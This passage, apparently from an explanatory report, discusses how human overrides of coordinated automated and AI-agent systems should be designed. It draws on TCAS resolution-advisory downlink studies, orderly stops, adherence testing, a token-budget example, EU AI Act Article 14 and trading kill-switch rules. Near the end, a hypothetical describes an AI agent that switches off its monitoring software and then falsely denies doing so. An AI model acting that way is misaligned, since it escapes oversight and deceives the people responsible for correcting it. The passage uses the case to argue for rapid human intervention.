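In the unmanned-vehicle experiment, the software reassigned all four vehicles whenever an operator added a task, and the best operators got good results. This gives some indirect support for treating overrides as changes to the whole plan. But the experiment did not compare this design with one that let operators redirect a single vehicle, so it can't show how much the reassignment helped.

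### Telling the others about an override

An override does less harm if the other parties learn of it in time to adjust. A message helps only if they read it. In the personal-assistant experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, teams did much better when the software stopped agents from placing an order until they had read their messages.

In aviation, the equivalent proposal is RA downlink, which automatically sends RAs to the controller's screen. *TCAS RA Display to Controllers* (2017), a study by the Belgian air traffic organisation Belgocontrol, reports that en-route controllers learn of an RA from the pilot an average of 29 seconds after it begins, which is often too late to help. With a downlink, they would know within 8.9 seconds in 95% of cases. According to SKYbrary's *RA Downlink* (2025), pilots report only 48% of advisories to climb or descend.

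At Überlingen, the advisories began just as the controller finished his first instruction to descend, so a downlink would not have prevented it. He repeated the instruction 7 seconds later, and a display with a 2-second delay, which the Czech system achieves, could have warned him before then. Even a delay of 8.9 seconds would have left about 27 seconds to withdraw the instruction. But he soon moved to another workstation, so he might have missed the warning.

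Giving controllers more information can also lead them to intervene more. EUROCONTROL's *Report on RA Downlink Contingency Tree Study* (2007) estimates that for every 1,000 collisions that would happen despite TCAS, the downlink would prevent 144 but cause 95 new ones, leaving 951. In 71 of the new collisions, the controller's intervention would undo TCAS's solution. In the other 24, the aircraft would have missed each other even without TCAS.

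Several of the model's assumptions explain how this could happen. Controllers contradict the displayed advisory in 5% of their new instructions. The display can also be out of date, showing "climb" after TCAS has reversed the advisory to "descend", so a controller who tries to support TCAS may contradict it. About a third of advisories would reach the screen with less than 20 seconds left, too late, under the model's assumptions, for the controller to help.

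EUROCONTROL called many of these inputs best guesses and said the result was not clear-cut. If the downlink caused about 50% more collisions than estimated, it would have no net benefit.

Experiments have not settled whether showing controllers TCAS resolution advisories (RAs) is beneficial. EUROCONTROL's *RADE-2A Experimental Report* (2007) describes a test with 12 controllers from four European centres. According to SKYbrary, the series of simulations that included this test found that the display improved controllers' awareness and made them less likely to instruct aircraft that were responding to an RA, with no sign that they focused too much on the alert. A later trial at Langen, described in SESAR's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink* (2014), was inconclusive about safety, partly because it could not reproduce authentic advisories. Licu (2015), in *Why display TCAS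 resolution advisories at controller working positions*, wrote that no study had demonstrated convincing benefits.

The international controllers' association, IFATCA, opposes the display because an automatic message does not confirm that the crew is following the RA. Such confirmation matters in any coordinated system. As Belgocontrol explains, a pilot who reports an RA by radio also tells the controller that the crew is following it and that the aircraft is leaving its assigned path. If controllers stop giving instructions whenever they see an automatic message, a crew that ignores TCAS may get no help from anyone.

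Countries have set different rules on whether controllers see resolution advisories (RAs) and how they should respond. In 2017, Hungarian controllers could see RAs but had to disregard them when giving instructions until the pilot confirmed them. Czech controllers also remained responsible for separation until the pilot's report, but they were trained not to contradict a displayed RA. Britain's regulator prohibited the display, partly because controllers might stop giving instructions when they should continue. A notice therefore needs a rule for what its recipient should do and who is responsible until the notice is confirmed.

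### A safe state for a full stop

Stopping an entire system avoids mixing two plans only if stopping is safe. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a broker that halts all trading may already have bought only half of a hedge. Designers therefore need to decide in advance whether each unfinished action should continue, pause or be undone.

TCAS has a built-in way to withdraw from coordination. Belgocontrol notes that when an aircraft's ground-proximity or wind-shear warning is active, TCAS automatically stops issuing RAs and provides only traffic information until 10 seconds after the warning ends. The unit selects no climb or descent during that time, so it doesn't transmit a direction that its pilot might not fly. This is clearer than leaving TCAS active while the crew silently ignores it, although the simulations give different estimates of how much more dangerous that is than flying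 without TCAS.

Suppose one AI agent is moving a company's files to a new server while another updates the programs that use them. If both stop instantly, some programs may look for files in the wrong place. A safer procedure would be to finish moving the current file, block further changes and keep the originals until a person has checked both servers.

An orderly stop takes time, which can be expensive. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, so a two-minute shutdown procedure would have cost roughly $20 million more than disconnecting immediately. Systems that can do harm quickly need an emergency stop as well as an orderly one, and staff need to know when to use each. Designers also have to test both, because a state they assume is safe may turn out to be dangerous.

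### Showing what an override will change

Before a person confirms an override, the software could simulate the rest of the plan and show the likely result. In the earlier travel example, telling the user about the flight raised the average value of the trip from 6 to 10.5. The display would only need to show that refusing the hotel would leave the traveller with a flight and nowhere to stay.

Laboratory evidence on such displays is mixed. A display that predicted a robot swarm's movements helped operators cope with delayed communication. But in the experiment with four simulated aircraft, people who could see predictions of their future workload did poorly in the busier session, apparently because they spent too long improving later parts of the schedule. Showing every consequence of an override could have the same effect.

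The forecast may also be wrong, especially if it depends on how other people will react. There is rarely time for a useful forecast during an RA, and a person should not have to study one before stopping an action that is already doing harm. In urgent cases, the software could pause the action first and show the consequences afterwards.

### Testing at several adherence levels

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet encourage organisations to run an "adherence-robustness analysis" before they deploy an algorithm, to test how well it performs when people follow only some of its advice. Organisations can use the results to decide whether to recompute the advice for partial adherence, improve training or leave the system off.

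The European study of automatic responses shows why testing only at full compliance is not enough. SESAR simulated 13 combinations of delay and acceleration, with the system on half or all of the aircraft and with two levels of compliance. At full compliance, every combination reduced the risk, including those with a 7-second delay. The danger of the long delay appeared only when some crews still ignored TCAS.

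The tests should also reflect how people depart from advice. SESAR assumed that 30% of crews ignored resolution advisories below about 5,000 feet and 10% did so above, which is more realistic than a single rate. But the simulated crews who ignored an advisory did nothing, so the simulation left out the more dangerous response of flying the opposite way. For a series of decisions, the tests should distinguish someone who follows every step of the advice in 90% of cases from someone who follows 90% of the steps in every case.

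Such tests are easier with software agents, because a developer can rerun the same task many times. A plan with ten parts has 1,024 possible combinations of followed and overridden parts, but only 56 of them involve two overrides or fewer. Running those 56 would reveal any pair of parts that depend strongly on each other, but would miss problems that arise only with three or more overrides.

The developer also needs to know what people would do after each override and how well they would perform without the system. Finding this out is probably the most expensive part, since it takes people's time and they may lack practice working unaided.

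### A cancelled job in a shared token budget

The following example adapts the token-budget experiment by Paliskara and colleagues to show how notice and replanning would work after a human override. It adds a supervisor and uses invented numbers. The budget is 100 million tokens, and four agents each have one job.

| Job | Tokens needed | Value if finished |
|---|---|---|
| A prepares test data | 30 million | 0 by itself |
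| B tests a product with A's data | 50 million | 10 |
| C runs routine checks | 20 million | 2 |
| D runs an experiment for a paper | 70 million | 6 |

The planning software chooses A, B and C, which use the whole budget and are worth 12 together. Without the software, people would have chosen C and D, which are worth 8 together. The supervisor notices that A will use 30 million tokens on a job with no value of its own, and cancels A.

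If nobody tells the other agents, B uses its 50 million tokens and then fails because it has no data. C finishes, but D never starts because the plan did not include it. The night's work is worth 2, less than it would be under either full deference or full manual control.

Suppose the software pauses B as soon as the supervisor cancels A, then makes a new plan. It drops B and runs C and D, for a value of 8. The cancellation still lowers the value by 4 compared with the original plan, but the result is no longer worse than manual control.

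The later the notice arrives, the fewer tokens remain for other work. Suppose B has started preparatory work and is using 10 million tokens an hour. If the notice arrives within an hour, enough tokens remain for both C and D. If it arrives after one to three hours, the software can run D but not C, for a value of 6. After three hours, too few tokens remain for D, and the value falls back to 2.

The software should pause B directly, since B might not read a message in time. It should also choose the new plan, because the agents might do poorly if they had to sort out the freed budget among themselves. In the release-queue experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, separate agents merged only 19% to 49% of pairs of fixes in the right order of value, compared with 97% to 100% for a single coordinator.

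A warning that B needed A's data might have stopped the supervisor from cancelling A. But suppose the data contained private medical records and using them would cause 20 in damage. The original plan would then be worth −8, so even an unannounced cancellation, worth 2, would be better. The supervisor should then cancel A immediately, and replanning would still raise the result to 8.

### What the rules say about partial overrides

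Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. The current text, published in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can disregard, override or reverse an output "in any particular situation". Overseers must also be able to intervene or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

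The article does not mention how overriding one output affects the others. If a system assigns jobs to four agents, "output" could mean the whole plan or each assignment. The article requires overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, and a provider could reasonably take this to include warning them about dependent actions. The requirement for a safe state also addresses the danger of stopping, but it applies to halting the system, not to reversing a single output.

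Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It has no similar warning about harmful overrides. It also doesn't require an overseer to inform the people overseeing a different system, which would be the important step if two companies' agents had made a joint plan.

Providers have time to work out the details. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review and the law firm CMS.

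Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that use trading algorithms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. They must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. That information helps a firm cancel all the orders from one strategy together.

However, such a kill switch cancels only orders that haven't been executed. If a firm has already bought share A and its short sale of share B is still pending, cancelling all orders leaves the firm holding A without the hedge. A full stop can therefore have the same effect as a selective override. The regulation also requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, but this mainly protects the market, not the firm's hedge.

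American rules give firms more discretion. The SEC's market access rule, which the agency enforced against Knight Capital, requires brokers to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits but doesn't prescribe a kill switch. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, proposed a kill-switch requirement for algorithmic traders but withdrew the proposal in 2020. A limit applied to each order separately can also break a joint plan. If the purchase of A uses up the limit, the control may block the short sale of B.

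Official guidance on AI agents has begun to cover systems with several agents. On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* (CISA, 2026). The guidance focuses on AI agents working together, according to *Interagency AI agent guidance*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith. In a passage quoted in *Five Eyes to Enterprises*, a newsletter from the AI company TinyFish, the guidance tells organisations to expect unexpected behaviour and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

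Reversibility would make partial overrides less harmful, because people could undo the actions that depended on the cancelled one. Containment could make them more harmful if it isolated one agent and left the others waiting for its work. These principles alone don't determine which other agents to pause or inform.

Singapore's government launched its own guidance in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dates from May. According to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, organisations should limit agents' powers and define significant checkpoints at which a human must approve their actions. The placement of these checkpoints matters in coordinated systems because a person who approves each agent's actions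 separately may reject one after the others have begun. Reviewing the joint plan before it starts allows that person to reject all of it.

### Narrow overrides or larger ones

The main argument for fewer and larger interventions is that people can check a whole plan at a few points where it is still safe to stop or change it, so they make fewer changes that conflict with actions already under way. Reviewing whole plans also gives them more time to understand each decision. In *AutoResearchClaw*, human input at six decision points led to much better papers than input at all 23 stages, but the comparison covered only ten topics, which is too few to settle the question.

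But a coordinated system can be wrong as a whole, and good coordination then makes the error more damaging. Agents that share a model or a false assumption may all make the same mistake. A review at the next checkpoint may come too late, so the person overseeing the system may be right to break the plan.

People also need to be able to step in quickly. Suppose an agent takes a routine instruction as permission to switch off the software that monitors it, then falsely denies having done so. If people waited for the next checkpoint to intervene, the agent would run unmonitored until then. The system also should not rely on such an agent to tell the other agents that someone has stopped it.

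People can also be discouraged from intervening at all if the only intervention available is a large one. Suppose an action might do 50 units of harm. If stopping only that action does 2 units of harm, it is worth stopping when the chance of harm exceeds 4%. If the only option is to shut down the whole system, which does 30 units of harm, the shutdown is worthwhile only when that chance exceeds 60%. A supervisor who thinks the chance is 20% would stop the single action but would not shut down the system.

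If the narrow stop disrupts other agents and this adds 15 to its cost, it is worth using only when the chance of damage exceeds 34%, so the supervisor who puts that chance at 20% should no longer use it. If the software can pause the dependent actions and replan, reducing the stop's total cost to 5, the threshold falls to 10% and the stop is worth using again.

The two approaches are therefore compatible when the other actions can wait. A person can stop one action immediately, without giving a reason or studying a forecast, while the software pauses any actions that depend on it. People can then decide whether to resume, revise or abandon the whole plan. Two aircraft on a collision course cannot pause, so their crews need to know in advance whose instructions to follow.
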